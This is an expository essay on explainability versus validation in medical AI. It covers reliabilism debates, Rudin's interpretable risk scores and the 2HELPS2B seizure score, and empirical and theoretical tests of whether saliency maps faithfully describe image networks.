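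Durán and Jongsma don't claim that a justified belief is enough to act on. They describe software that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If it predicts a raised risk, some doctors will give antibiotics at once for safety. Others, also for safety, will wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups can believe the prediction and still disagree about what to do. So they want doctors to keep discussing the options with patients and families, and software to rank several suitable treatments rather than name one. They think a system that offers a single treatment threatens patients' autonomy by removing the choice, even if everyone could read the code.

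Critics of Durán and Jongsma thought the distinction between believing and acting needed more attention. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) begin with it in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They find some of the arguments compelling but still see reasons to fear black-box algorithms. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma say that the most prominent worry the commentaries shared was about the merits of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

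### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

The comparison with drugs holds up as a point about justification, because a trial can show that something works before anybody knows why. But the result is harder to rely on at a hospital that took no part in the trial.

Grote warns that a model can malfunction at a new hospital, even though its parameters haven't changed, because the hospital may use different cameras, treat different patients or label its data differently. Deep networks are especially vulnerable because they use so many input variables and tend to rely more on an image's texture, such as its lighting, than on shapes such as the outline of a tumour. Drugs have part of the same problem, since patients' bodies also differ between hospitals, which is why London worries about applying trial results in the clinic. But a drug's effect doesn't depend on which cameras the clinic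 uses.

Durán and Jongsma give an example that complicates a simple comparison with drugs. Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre in New York and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A model can also become less reliable over time. In her 2020 talk, Ghassemi asked what happens when a new disease or a pandemic arrives and nobody updates the model fast enough.

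A single good trial is weaker evidence for a model than for a drug, and a hospital has to test the software on its own patients and keep testing it. This supports more validation but doesn't by itself justify a role for explanations. Grote says that understanding a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to work in new places. Developers could instead train it on larger and more varied data or remove the misleading features beforehand. He doubts that either would be enough alone, because privacy rules restrict the sharing of medical data and there are usually too many misleading features to remove. In that case, knowing what a model relies on helps people predict where it will fail. A hospital about to adopt the readable pneumonia score can check in advance whether its staff record fever the same way as staff at the hospital that built it. With the network, it may learn of such a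 difference only from the errors.

The comparison also holds only if software goes through the trials that regulators require for drugs. Most AI devices on the American market in 2021 had been authorized through a route that usually requires no such trials, so a doctor who trusted one as much as an approved drug would often have been relying on trials that never took place.

### What defenders of explanation reply

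Cinà and colleagues answer the validation-first authors point by point. They reject the choice between evaluation and explanation as a false one and give examples of how the need for explanation varies. Software that speeds up image reconstruction in the background may need no explanation, while software that predicts complications may need a lot if doctors are supposed to evaluate the reasons behind its predictions. Calling explanation "secondary" for all medical AI doesn't help anyone tell these cases apart.

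Cinà and colleagues also think their opponents view trials too favourably. Trials often enrol unrepresentative patients, depart from ordinary clinical practice and go out of date quickly. They are slow and expensive, and most drugs that enter them fail. For these reasons, Cinà and colleagues would be wary of starting many trials of tools whose workings nobody understands. Explanations could help developers weed out implausible models before a trial and help trialists decide which patient characteristics to balance between the groups.

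London cites the failure rate of drugs to show how little a plausible theory is worth, while Cinà and colleagues cite it as a reason to check plausibility before the trial. London has the stronger argument about drugs, since developers already had theories when they chose the candidates, and most of the candidates failed anyway. But checking plausibility is more likely to succeed when the aim is only to screen out a pneumonia model that relies on a metal marker at the edge of an X-ray. Even without a theory of the disease, a reviewer can see that the marker has nothing to do with pneumonia.

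Their next reply is that drugs are the wrong comparison. Only specialists may operate a radiography machine, and they have to know something about how it works, because it can fail in ways that people want to control. Complex software seems more like that machine than like a drug. Durán and Jongsma use a similar example to argue the opposite, noting that doctors take responsibility for MRI scans without being able to explain fully how the scanner works. The two examples are compatible if users need to know how a device fails but can leave the rest to engineers. In that case, heat maps are an odd way to teach users about failures. A morning's training on the kinds of patients and images that the software gets wrong would be closer to what a radiographer learns.

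Cinà and colleagues worry most that people will lose control of AI, which can spread very quickly through a health system and affect a large share of the population. They don't think validation alone can prevent this. Even if every tool in a hospital had passed its trials, doctors might merely carry out interventions that work, with no way to engage with the reasons for the machine's output. Cinà and colleagues fear that care would then become dehumanising. They also cite earlier work arguing that automation erodes people's skills.

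No trial of a single tool would detect this, so the worry is fair. But Cinà and colleagues offer no evidence that explanations would prevent it, and an unfaithful explanation would give doctors only a feeling of control. London would keep people in charge by confining each system to the tasks it has been validated for and continuing to check it. That gives control to regulators and hospitals, but it doesn't ensure that the doctor at the bedside keeps some, as Cinà and colleagues want. Despite their alarm, they would let developers choose whether to use explanation methods. They would ask developers to justify their choice of method, and would prefer a simple, readable model whenever possible.

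### Explanation to invite use, validation to permit it

Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, assigns different roles to two kinds of trust. Clinicians gain intrinsic trust when a model's outputs are interpretable and fit their own reasoning. Extrinsic trust rests on evidence that the model performs reliably with different patients under real conditions. Kelly expects clinicians to need intrinsic trust before they will engage with a tool, but wants health systems to base deployment decisions on extrinsic trust: "explainability fosters engagement, but validation governs deployment".

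He spells out the extrinsic part as three promises that go with the software. The reliability promise is mainly about calibration, which means that among patients to whom the model gives an 80% chance of disease, about 80% turn out to have it. A common measure sorts the predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

expected calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |observed rateᵢ − predicted rateᵢ|,

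where *n*ᵢ is the number of patients in group *i* and *N* is the total. If a model gives 50 patients a 90% risk and 40 of them have the disease, the gap is 10 points. If it gives another 50 patients 60% and 30 have it, the gap is zero, so the overall error is 5%.

The scope and equity promise specifies which patients the model is for and includes separate results by age, sex, ethnicity and type of illness. This information would have warned the doctor about using the dosing program for patients with kidney disease. The shift and uncertainty promise requires the model to become less confident when a patient differs from those in its training data, and to pass such cases to a person.

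Kelly calls this a contract, meaning a professional agreement rather than a legal one. The vendor produces the evidence, and the health system's governance staff and a clinical safety officer check it every year and whenever the model or the mix of patients changes. If the figures differ materially from those at deployment, the hospital must recalibrate the model, narrow its stated scope or, if necessary, suspend it. This partly answers the objection about drugs, because it treats validation results as something that expires.

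His illustration is PrISM, a prototype that suggests an initial treatment for people referred to Denmark's national internet-based mental health service. The study behind it used data from 1,068 patients, and the model's multiclass calibration error was 4.10%. PrISM is itself an interpretable network, so it doesn't show whether the arrangement would work for a black box whose explanations come from a second model.

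Most of the measures have no accepted threshold, so each hospital would have to decide how large a change counts as a breach. PrISM measures uncertainty by negative log-likelihood, which depends on the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Hospitals cannot calculate this for a new referral because they do not yet know the correct answer. Kelly's own list includes predictive entropy, which avoids this problem because it depends only on how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers.

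Kelly's minimum package of evidence contains accuracy, calibration and subgroup results, which all describe the model's outputs. The larger omission is a required trial comparing patients treated with the tool and patients treated without it. London would have insisted on that comparison before a hospital started using the software.

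## Whether interpretable models are less accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate than black boxes. One task on which an interpretable model matched the best black box would prove her right. But a hospital also needs to know how often this happens, with what kinds of data, and how much less accurate interpretable models are in the other cases.

### Tables, images and what counts as simple

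The claim is strongest for tables whose columns all mean something to a doctor, such as age, blood pressure or a previous stroke. Rudin writes that once someone has prepared such data properly, complicated methods often do no better than simple ones. The complicated methods include deep networks and boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The simple ones include logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and turns the total into a probability. She cites work on medical records in which logistic regression performed as well as deep networks.

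The claim that interpretable models can be as accurate as other models is weakest for images, raw signals and free text. A short list of pixels would be no easier to understand than a long one. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages with images, though she thinks developers can build some kinds of interpretability into a network without losing accuracy.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that noise explains why neural networks do better on some problems than others. A problem is noisy when the same information can go with different outcomes. For example, one of two patients with identical records may have a stroke within the year while the other doesn't. Recognising a chair in a photograph isn't noisy, because the same picture always has the same correct answer. She says neural networks dominate problems like chair recognition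 but haven't made noticeable progress on many noisy ones "because they can't".

In the essay, Rudin responds to the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote in 2001 that accuracy generally requires complex methods. She thinks he was comparing black boxes with the wrong simple models, probably straight-line formulas and trees built by CART, a 1984 program that relies on rules of thumb. Software can now find an accurate small tree in seconds or minutes. Another option is an additive model, which gives each variable its own curve and adds up the curves' values. A straight-line formula must add the same risk for every extra year of age, but a curve can stay flat until 50 and then climb. A doctor can still read the model one variable at a time.

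Widening the definition makes Rudin's case easier to support but less impressive. One of her examples is Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac and commented on Breiman's paper. His models with 27 to 36 variables all performed the same on test data, and his scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. But 27 variables is well past Rudin's own limit of about seven things that a person can handle at once. An auditor could work through a scorecard with 27 entries, but no doctor would add it up at the bedside. When someone reports that a readable model lost no accuracy, it's worth checking how long the model was.

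### How software learns a short score

Developers who want a short model need a rule for how much accuracy they will give up to keep it short. Rudin has the software search for the model that minimises

share of training patients misclassified + λ × number of conditions.

The number λ (lambda) is the extra error the developers would accept to remove one condition. Suppose one model has 5 conditions and misclassifies 20% of patients, and another has 30 conditions and misclassifies 15%. If λ is 0.01, the short model scores 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.25 and the long one scores 0.15 + 30 × 0.01 = 0.45. Lower is better, so the software picks the short model. If λ is 0.001, the scores are 0.205 and 0.180, and it picks the long one. The choice switches at λ = 0.002, where the penalty for 25 extra conditions equals the five percentage points of error they remove.

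The developers decide how strongly to prefer simplicity when they choose λ. They can try several values and test each resulting model on held-out patients, but they can't determine from the data whether a score that fits on a card is worth five more mistakes per hundred patients. That depends on how serious the mistakes are and whether anyone would use the longer model.

Medical scores add another restriction, which is that the points should be small whole numbers. RiskSLIM, a program that Rudin helped to develop, allows whole numbers from −10 to 10 and minimises

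average of log(1 + exp(−*yᵢsᵢ*)) + λ × number of conditions with non-zero points,

where *sᵢ* is patient *i*'s total, including a constant that is the same for everyone, and *yᵢ* is +1 if the patient had the outcome and −1 if not. The first part punishes confident mistakes. A patient with a total of 3 who did have the outcome adds about 0.05 to the sum before averaging, and one with the same total who didn't adds about 3.05. A total of 0, which amounts to a probability of one half, adds 0.69 either way. This pushes the software towards totals that work as probabilities as well as rankings.

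Finding the best point score is hard because choosing six conditions out of 24 and giving each a non-zero whole number from −10 to 10 allows more than eight trillion different scores. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression avoids this search but can lose information. For example, three weights of 0.4 would all round to zero, so a patient with all three conditions would get no points for them instead of 1.2. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) describes a program that rounds one weight at a time, choosing the rounding that keeps the objective it is minimizing lowest, and then changes single point values until no such change helps. The program also calculates a lower bound on the objective, so developers know how much better an undiscovered score could be. Before he had this software, one of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding and dropping variables and rounding weights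 by hand.

### Why an accurate short model might exist

None of this guarantees that a good short score is there to find. Rudin's reason for expecting one is that many data sets allow a great many models that are almost equally good. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes in entirely different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

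{ *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(best model in *F*) + θ },

where *F* is the family of models under consideration, *L* is the error on the training data and θ (theta) is a tolerance. If the best model misclassifies 15% of patients and θ is 0.01, every model with an error of 16% or less belongs to the set.

According to this argument, when outcomes are partly random, a complicated model fits some of the randomness in its training data and does worse on new patients. Developers therefore use less complicated models, many of which perform about equally well. If this set of equally good models is large, it probably contains whole groups of similar models. For example, one model might relate temperature to the risk of infection with a wiggly curve. A smoother curve close to it makes nearly the same predictions, so if the group is broad enough, it also includes the smoother curve.

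*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several unrelated methods, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression, on the same data as a quick check on whether an accurate simple model is likely to exist. If the methods perform about equally well, the Rashomon set (the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one) is probably large, and a simple model is more likely to be found. Semenova and colleagues studied 52 public data sets, making decision trees deeper or polynomial formulas longer step by step. In all 52, the training error of the best model first fell and then stayed roughly level. That supports the idea that extra complexity soon stops helping, but only within fairly simple families of models. A deep network might find a pattern that no tree or polynomial in the experiment could represent.

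Rudin says the argument requires enough noise and simple models that can approximate the complicated ones. Models that use a short list of pixels fail the second condition, however noisy the diagnosis is. The argument also establishes only that an accurate simple score exists, and someone must still find it before a hospital can use it.

Noise makes a complicated pattern hard to detect in a few thousand patients, but it doesn't make the pattern simpler. With records from several million, chance matters less, and a complicated model may pick up something real that a short score misses. Also, with θ at 0.01, a model counts as almost as good as the best even if it misclassifies 1,000 more people in every 100,000.

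Models that are equally accurate on average can also disagree about individual patients. Rudin sees this as an advantage, because doctors can choose whichever model makes most sense to them. But a patient rated high-risk by one model and low-risk by another may reasonably ask why the hospital picked the one it did, and the hospital can't give accuracy as the reason.

### A readable score for seizures

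The seizure score 2HELPS2B is a good medical test of these ideas because doctors built it with RiskSLIM and then tried it on new patients. Critically ill people can have seizures without visible signs, so hospitals look for them with continuous EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity over many hours. The equipment and staff are expensive. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* points out that where resources are limited, long monitoring for some patients may restrict access for others.

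Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, analyzed 5,427 recordings from 4,772 patients at three American hospitals. They used software to select at most six of 24 candidate variables. The resulting score gives two points for brief bursts of rhythmic activity and one point each for four other EEG patterns and for a previous seizure. A patient with the brief bursts and a previous seizure scores three points, which corresponds to a 50% risk of seizure. No points corresponds to 5%, and five points to 88%.

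The researchers compared the score with two logistic regressions. They measured ranking by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had a seizure than to one who didn't. Calibration error here is how far the predicted risks were from the actual seizure rates.

| Model | Variables | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2HELPS2B | 6 | 0.819 | 2.7% |
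| Logistic regression under the same limits | at most 6 | 0.821 | 8.9% |
| Logistic regression without the limits | 21 | 0.837 | 2.0% |

The short score ranked patients slightly less well than the 21-variable formula. In 1,000 pairs of patients, it would put about 18 fewer pairs in the right order. Most doctors would probably accept that in return for a score they can add up in their heads. The regression in the middle row ranked patients as well as 2HELPS2B did, but its percentages were much further off. AUC doesn't measure that error, which matters because a doctor deciding how long to monitor someone relies on the percentage.

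The researchers tried more than 1,100 settings for the rival regressions, so the comparison avoided the poor tuning that Rudin often finds in such studies. But both rivals were also formulas, and nobody ran a neural network or boosted trees on the data. The study therefore measures how much accuracy is lost by shortening a formula, but not how much is lost by giving up a black box. The score also depends on trained reviewers who turned hours of brain waves into named patterns. A network that reads the raw signal might detect something the reviewers have no name for.

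The score has held up fairly well elsewhere. Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, applied it unchanged to 2,111 new patients at six centres, one of them in Brussels. The AUC was 0.804 and the calibration error was 4.0%, within the 5% limit they had set as necessary for clinical use. But at every score above zero, more patients had seizures than predicted. Among those with two points, 34% had a seizure, against a predicted 27%. A doctor can correct for this at her own hospital by changing the percentages printed under the score, without changing the points.

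Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, tested the score under harder conditions, on 670 routine recordings at a Taiwanese hospital, most of them only 20 to 30 minutes long. Of the recordings that scored one point, 12% were followed by a seizure within a day, matching the original prediction. All of those that scored four points or more were too, but there were only five. The match at 12% is partly luck, because the original researchers counted seizures, many detectable only by EEG, that occurred during long recordings, whereas the Taiwanese team counted clinical seizures after the recording.

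### Comparisons that favour the black box

Readable models are less accurate in some comparisons. In the experiments that Selbæk and Hammer used to test explanation methods, the black box had an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for a readable additive model fitted directly to the outcomes. They consider this a real loss of accuracy, and it is about as large as the gap between 2HELPS2B and the 21-variable formula. On these figures, shortening a formula reduced accuracy about as much as replacing a black box with a readable model. Selbæk and Hammer also found that a predictor built only from the black box's explanations performed nearly as well as the black box. They conclude that a user could keep the black box's accuracy and still learn most of what the additive model would have shown.

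*RegScore* (2025) presents a scoring method for pulmonary hypertension, high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Doctors diagnose it by checking whether certain measurements pass a threshold, so the method predicts a measurement as well as the diagnosis. It beat other scoring systems at the diagnosis, but it predicted the measurement less accurately than the best black box, and the paper describes a trade-off between interpretability and performance. That result fits the rest of the evidence. A short score can miss details that don't change a yes-or-no diagnosis but are needed to predict the exact value of a measurement.

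Genetic data may be a hard test for readable models, since one patient can have thousands of measurements. Bektaş and Gönen describe a method that sorts genes into known biological pathways and learns which pathways help to predict the size of a tumour. It was at least as accurate as alternatives such as random forests and used far fewer measurements. A biologist can see which pathways mattered, but she can't recompute a patient's prediction by hand. Rudin would allow this, because she wants each field to define interpretability for itself, but the model is still much harder to interpret than the six-item seizure score.

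### Medical images

For images, the candidate interpretable models are concept models and prototype networks. Prototype networks, such as the mammography one Grote describes, add up the similarities between parts of a new image and typical parts of training images. Rudin says the prototype networks her colleagues have trained are approximately as accurate as the black boxes they started from. She gives no figures, and her example is a network that identifies sparrows. Grote found no comparison of accuracy between the mammography network and a black box either.

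Koh and colleagues reported that their concept model graded knee arthritis about as accurately as an ordinary network. This was a favourable test, because the model's concepts included the main signs radiologists use to assign that grade. A concept model is less useful when the relevant information in an image has no name yet, for instance if a network could predict a future cancer from tissue that looks normal to a radiologist. The designers then have to accept either lower accuracy or concept leakage.

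Rudin's distinction between noisy and non-noisy problems doesn't settle what to expect on medical images, because some imaging tasks are noisier than others. Spotting a clear fracture on an X-ray is a non-noisy problem, like recognizing the chair in the photograph. A white patch that could be pneumonia or an old scar is noisier, and a forecast of who will fall ill in five years is noisier still. Readable models might catch up on the noisy tasks, but only if they can represent the relevant features of the image. For now it would be unwise to assume that their good results on tables will hold for scans. A fair test would compare a concept or prototype model with a current medical foundation model (a large network trained on many kinds of medical data and then adapted to a task) on the same scans, from hospitals that supplied no training data to either.

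### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Interpretable and black-box models often take unequal effort to build and maintain. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2026) compares a readable score for hospital patients' risk of falling with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. XGBoost works off the shelf, but a hospital needs specialists to deploy and maintain it. Building the readable score takes clinical knowledge, but the score is easy to audit afterwards. XGBoost will therefore have the advantage in a study that allows only an afternoon to build each model, but may lose it if the study also counts ten years of maintenance.

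Comparisons on a fixed data set also leave out what people learn from reading the model. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on the same data. The larger gains came after engineers read the models, noticed mistakes in the records and corrected them. That is a strong argument for trying a readable model first, even for a team that expects to use a black box eventually. It's a weaker argument against black boxes, because developers can train those on the corrected data too.

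Better prediction does not always help patients. Doctors can use 2HELPS2B to decide how long to keep monitoring: one hour for patients with no points, 12 hours for one point and at least 24 hours for two or more. Using the score this way would improve survival only if detecting more seizures does. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* describes a Swiss trial that randomly assigned 364 patients either to 30 to 48 hours of continuous EEG or to two 20-minute recordings. Continuous monitoring detected more seizures and related activity, but mortality after six months was similar in the two groups. The trial was small enough to miss a modest difference, and it tested the monitoring, not the score. Still, its result suggests that the 0.018 difference in AUC between the six-item score and the 21-variable formula matters little. The score may help most by identifying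 patients who can safely stop monitoring after an hour, which frees the machine for others.

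## Whether explanations added afterwards describe the model

Black boxes are most clearly better at reading scans, so a hospital that buys software for this will often get a black box with a heat map attached. As Rudin argues, a simple account of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere. Researchers have since tried to measure how wrong such accounts are, mostly by testing heat maps on image networks.

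### How three common methods work

A gradient saliency map measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

1. The software runs the X-ray through the network and takes the score *S* for one diagnosis.
2. For each pixel *xᵢ* it calculates the gradient ∂*S*/∂*xᵢ*, the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.
3. It colours each pixel by the size of that number.

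The map therefore shows how tiny changes to this one image affect the score. If the pneumonia score is already near its maximum, brightening the white patch may barely change it, so the patch can look unimportant.

Grad-CAM, a very common method for making medical heat maps, uses the network's last layer of image features. The sizes below come from *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026), whose network was trained on X-rays of 320 by 320 pixels.

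1. The software runs the X-ray through the network and keeps the last layer's output, which is 1,024 grids of 10 by 10 cells. Each grid records where some learned feature appears.
2. For each grid, it averages the gradient of the score over the cells. The average becomes the grid's weight.
3. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and replaces negative totals with zero.
4. It stretches the result over the X-ray.

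Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is why the blotch is vague. In networks of this type, the map's values add up to a fixed multiple of the score, plus a constant, before step 3 removes the negative ones. So Grad-CAM describes the network's last step exactly, but it doesn't show what the 1,024 features are.

SHAP gives each variable in a patient's record a share of the credit for the prediction.

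1. The software keeps some of the patient's variables, fills in the others with values from other people, and averages the model's outputs.
2. It adds one more of the patient's own values, say glucose, and notes how far the average moves.
3. It repeats this for every possible selection of the other variables. The weighted average of the changes is glucose's score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's average predicted risk is 10%. Its prediction for one patient is 20% using her glucose alone, 14% using her age alone and 30% using both. Glucose adds 10 points if it is included first and 16 if it is included second, so its score is the mean, 13. Age adds 4 or 10, so its score is 7. The scores sum to 20, the difference between her predicted risk and the average.

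Step 1 can create impossible patients. If a record holds weight in both kilograms and pounds, the software will run the model on a patient who weighs 60 kilograms and 220 pounds. Two models that make the same predictions for every real patient may make different predictions for this one, and then their SHAP scores differ too. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for two variables that always match.

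### Scrambling the network

In the best-known early test, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*) took networks trained on photographs and other simple pictures and replaced their learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output end and working back towards the input. After each step they made a new saliency map and compared it with the original. Replacing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change.

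The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomised. The maps from Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative values while calculating the gradient, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model. On a chest X-ray, such a method could clearly outline the heart and ribs even if the network had learned nothing about either.

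Two other methods gave mixed results. After several of the network's layers had been scrambled, a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in their maps. But the correlation between the old and new maps, taking into account whether each pixel raised or lowered the score, fell to about zero almost immediately. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks memorised their training pictures and could only guess on new ones. Guided Backprop's maps of these networks still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

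*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether Guided Backprop passes the 2018 test depends on the images and the task. It passed when an image contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Soft-CAM* (2025) found that, on retinal images, Guided Backprop matched clinicians' markings of disease more precisely than the paper's own interpretable method did. This agreement doesn't show whether the 2018 test was too harsh or whether a method that traces outlines tends to land on lesions because lesions have edges.

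Grad-CAM passed this test again in the 2026 chest X-ray study, where scrambling the network's final layer left almost no correlation with the original maps. Passing shows only that a map has some connection to the network, so the map could still be misleading.

### Comparing the maps with radiologists

Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared how well seven saliency methods and human experts located ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose from chest X-rays. The methods' heat maps did worse, Harvard Medical School reported. Radiologists outlined each finding, and the researchers counted a hit if the hottest point of the map fell inside the outline. Grad-CAM, one of the seven methods, scored a hit for 90% of enlarged hearts, compared with 97% for radiologists asked to mark one point. For lung lesions, which are much smaller, its hit rate was 22%, compared with about 86% for radiologists.

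Grad-CAM still hits fewer findings than radiologists do when it is applied to newer networks. Chapagai and his co-authors tested it on 520 findings from the same collection of X-rays. It hit 57.5% of them with a conventional image network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a more recent design. Radiologists hit 88.8%.

A map can miss the pneumonia and still be faithful to the network. If the network relies on a metal marker at the edge of the film, a faithful map should highlight the marker instead. The hit rate measures how often the map matches the radiologist's reading, and a mismatch could come from a fault in either the map or the network.

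Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a network's output is more likely to be right when its map looks sensible. They used 303,768 decisions per network, from the hospital that supplied the training data, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. For each finding that a network reported, they measured how strongly the highlighting concentrated on the chest, and checked whether this separated correct reports from false ones. At the original hospital, this measure had an AUC of 0.48 for the conventional network, no better than guessing, while the network's own confidence had an AUC of 0.65. Adding the map measure to a detector based on confidence did not improve it by more than 0.011 at any site.

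In Hanoi, about 57% of the conventional network's positive reports were false. Keeping only the half it was most confident in cut that to 42%, while keeping the half with maps centred most on the chest cut it only to 50%. The maps carried some information in Hanoi, but at the original hospital, reports with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong once the researchers allowed for confidence. A warning system tuned at the original hospital performed worse in Hanoi.

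This measure is a crude substitute for a doctor's judgement, because it ignores where on the chest the highlighting falls. No radiologist took part either, so we don't know what a person would have noticed. The study does identify a simpler safeguard, which is to reset the network's cut-off for a new hospital. At Stanford the conventional network's detection of fluid in the lungs fell from 42% of cases to under 1%, although it still ranked patients well. The cut-off was wrong for that hospital, and a sample of local X-rays with known diagnoses would have been enough to correct it.

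### Hiding what the map highlights

A more direct test of faithfulness is to hide parts of the image, starting with the most strongly highlighted, and measure how fast the network's confidence falls. If hiding the most highlighted region doesn't change its confidence, the network wasn't relying on that region.

The result of this test depends heavily on how parts of the image are hidden. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They hid patches of each scan in the order the map ranked them and averaged the network's confidence as more patches were hidden, so a lower score means a more faithful map. When they painted the patches black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random order scored 0.355. When they instead removed the patches from the network's calculation, Grad-CAM scored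 0.336 and a random order scored 0.512. Black patches probably disrupt the network's predictions wherever they are placed, because there were none in its training data. A researcher who used only black patches would conclude that the map was no better than chance.

The same two methods scored highest each time, and any change in their order was within the margin of error. So the choice of test affected how the methods compared with chance far more than which methods scored best. In a malignant example, nearly all the maps highlighted the lesion, including maps from methods that scored much worse. The network was right on only 57% of test scans. Poolpol and colleagues leave the link between these scores and clinical usefulness to future work.

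Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, applied a similar idea to vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words. Developers often make heat maps for these models from attention, the internal weights that control how much each patch of the image feeds into the answer. The researchers covered each of 256 patches with grey in turn and measured how much the answer changed. For MedGemma, a medical model from Google, the correlation between a patch's attention and its effect on the answer was −0.10 on one collection of chest X-rays and +0.06 on another, so brightness on the heat map was almost unrelated to effect.

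Another model, LLaVA-RAD, still produces a heat map even though it gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when it had only the text of the question. The researchers also report that no vision-language model put more than 22% of its highlighting inside the radiologists' outlines. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an ordinary chest X-ray classifier, which they included as a control and which passed their tests, put about 21% there.

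### Shortcuts that nobody has thought of

Developers often defend heat maps as a way to catch shortcuts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by training networks on images with planted shortcuts. In one test, they pasted a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of every child before puberty and trained a network to estimate bone age. To confirm that it had learned the shortcut, they added the tag to other children's X-rays and counted the network as faulty if its answer changed to "before puberty" more than 85% of the time. They also planted stripes and a blurred background, and built similar tests with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

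When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images that contained it, the maps mostly pointed to it. On a scale where 1 means the map matched a perfect explanation, the four saliency methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on the hand X-rays. Guided Backprop, the method that failed in 2018, did best. All four methods failed on the blur.

The maps had two serious problems. First, maps from a sound network also tended to highlight the tag, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61, so an engineer could wrongly conclude that the network used it. Second, on images without the tag, the faulty network's maps gave little sign that anything was wrong. For three of the four methods, they did look rather different from a sound network's maps, but an engineer who doesn't suspect a shortcut has no sound network to compare with, and an unusual map wouldn't lead her to look for a tag.

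In the same study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a faulty classifier, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with a saliency map, whether or not participants had heard about possible shortcuts. The maps made people warier but did not persuade them to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only among participants who knew about the possible shortcuts and saw results from a method that measures how much the output depends on a concept the user names. That method can test for a shortcut such as the tag only if someone thinks of it first.

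*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, though its title and that of the paper it answers both qualify their claims with "may". It proposes a different way to score how well explanations detect shortcuts that users don't know about, and argues that some types of explanation may detect them.

### What one explanation reveals about a function

All these experiments test particular methods, and a better method might do better. Günther's group offers a mathematical reason to doubt it. Take two models with a single input:

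*f*₁(*x*) = 2*x* and *f*₂(*x*) = 0.2 sin(10*x*).

Suppose two models each take a blood measurement *x* and recommend treatment when their output is positive. At *x* = 0 both output 0 and have a slope of 2, so a gradient explanation at that point is identical for the two. But at *x* = 0.4 the first outputs 0.8 and the second about −0.15, so they disagree about whether to treat a patient quite close to the first one. The explanation at *x* = 0 doesn't show this disagreement.

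The general definition starts from *F*, the family of functions that the model might belong to, given what the user already knows. The prediction for one patient narrows this to the functions that give the same output for her. The explanation narrows it again, to the functions that would also get the same explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the second narrowing makes the family less complex. They measure complexity by how well the family can fit pure noise:

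*Rₙ*(*F*) = average of [ the highest value, over all *f* in *F*, of (1/*n*) Σ *σᵢ f*(*xᵢ*) ],

where the *xᵢ* are *n* random patients and each *σᵢ* is +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin. A family of straight lines can't follow many coin tosses. A family of all differentiable functions can, and it can still do so after somebody fixes the slope at one point, because a function may bend as sharply as it likes just beside that point. So for that family a gradient explanation is uninformative. SHAP scores are uninformative too if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, even though SHAP looks at many more patients than a gradient does.

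Users can, however, learn about other patients from an explanation if they know that the model is simple in the right way. Suppose the developer guarantees that the slope never changes by more than 1 for each unit of *x*. This excludes *f*₂, whose slope changes from 2 to −2 within about 0.3 units. If a model has output 0 and slope 2 at *x* = 0, its output at *x* = 0.4 must then be between 0.72 and 0.88. For SHAP, a limit on the depth of the tree is enough. The developer can also leave the model unrestricted and instead guarantee that the explanation is locally stable, meaning that it changes only slowly within a stated distance of the patient.

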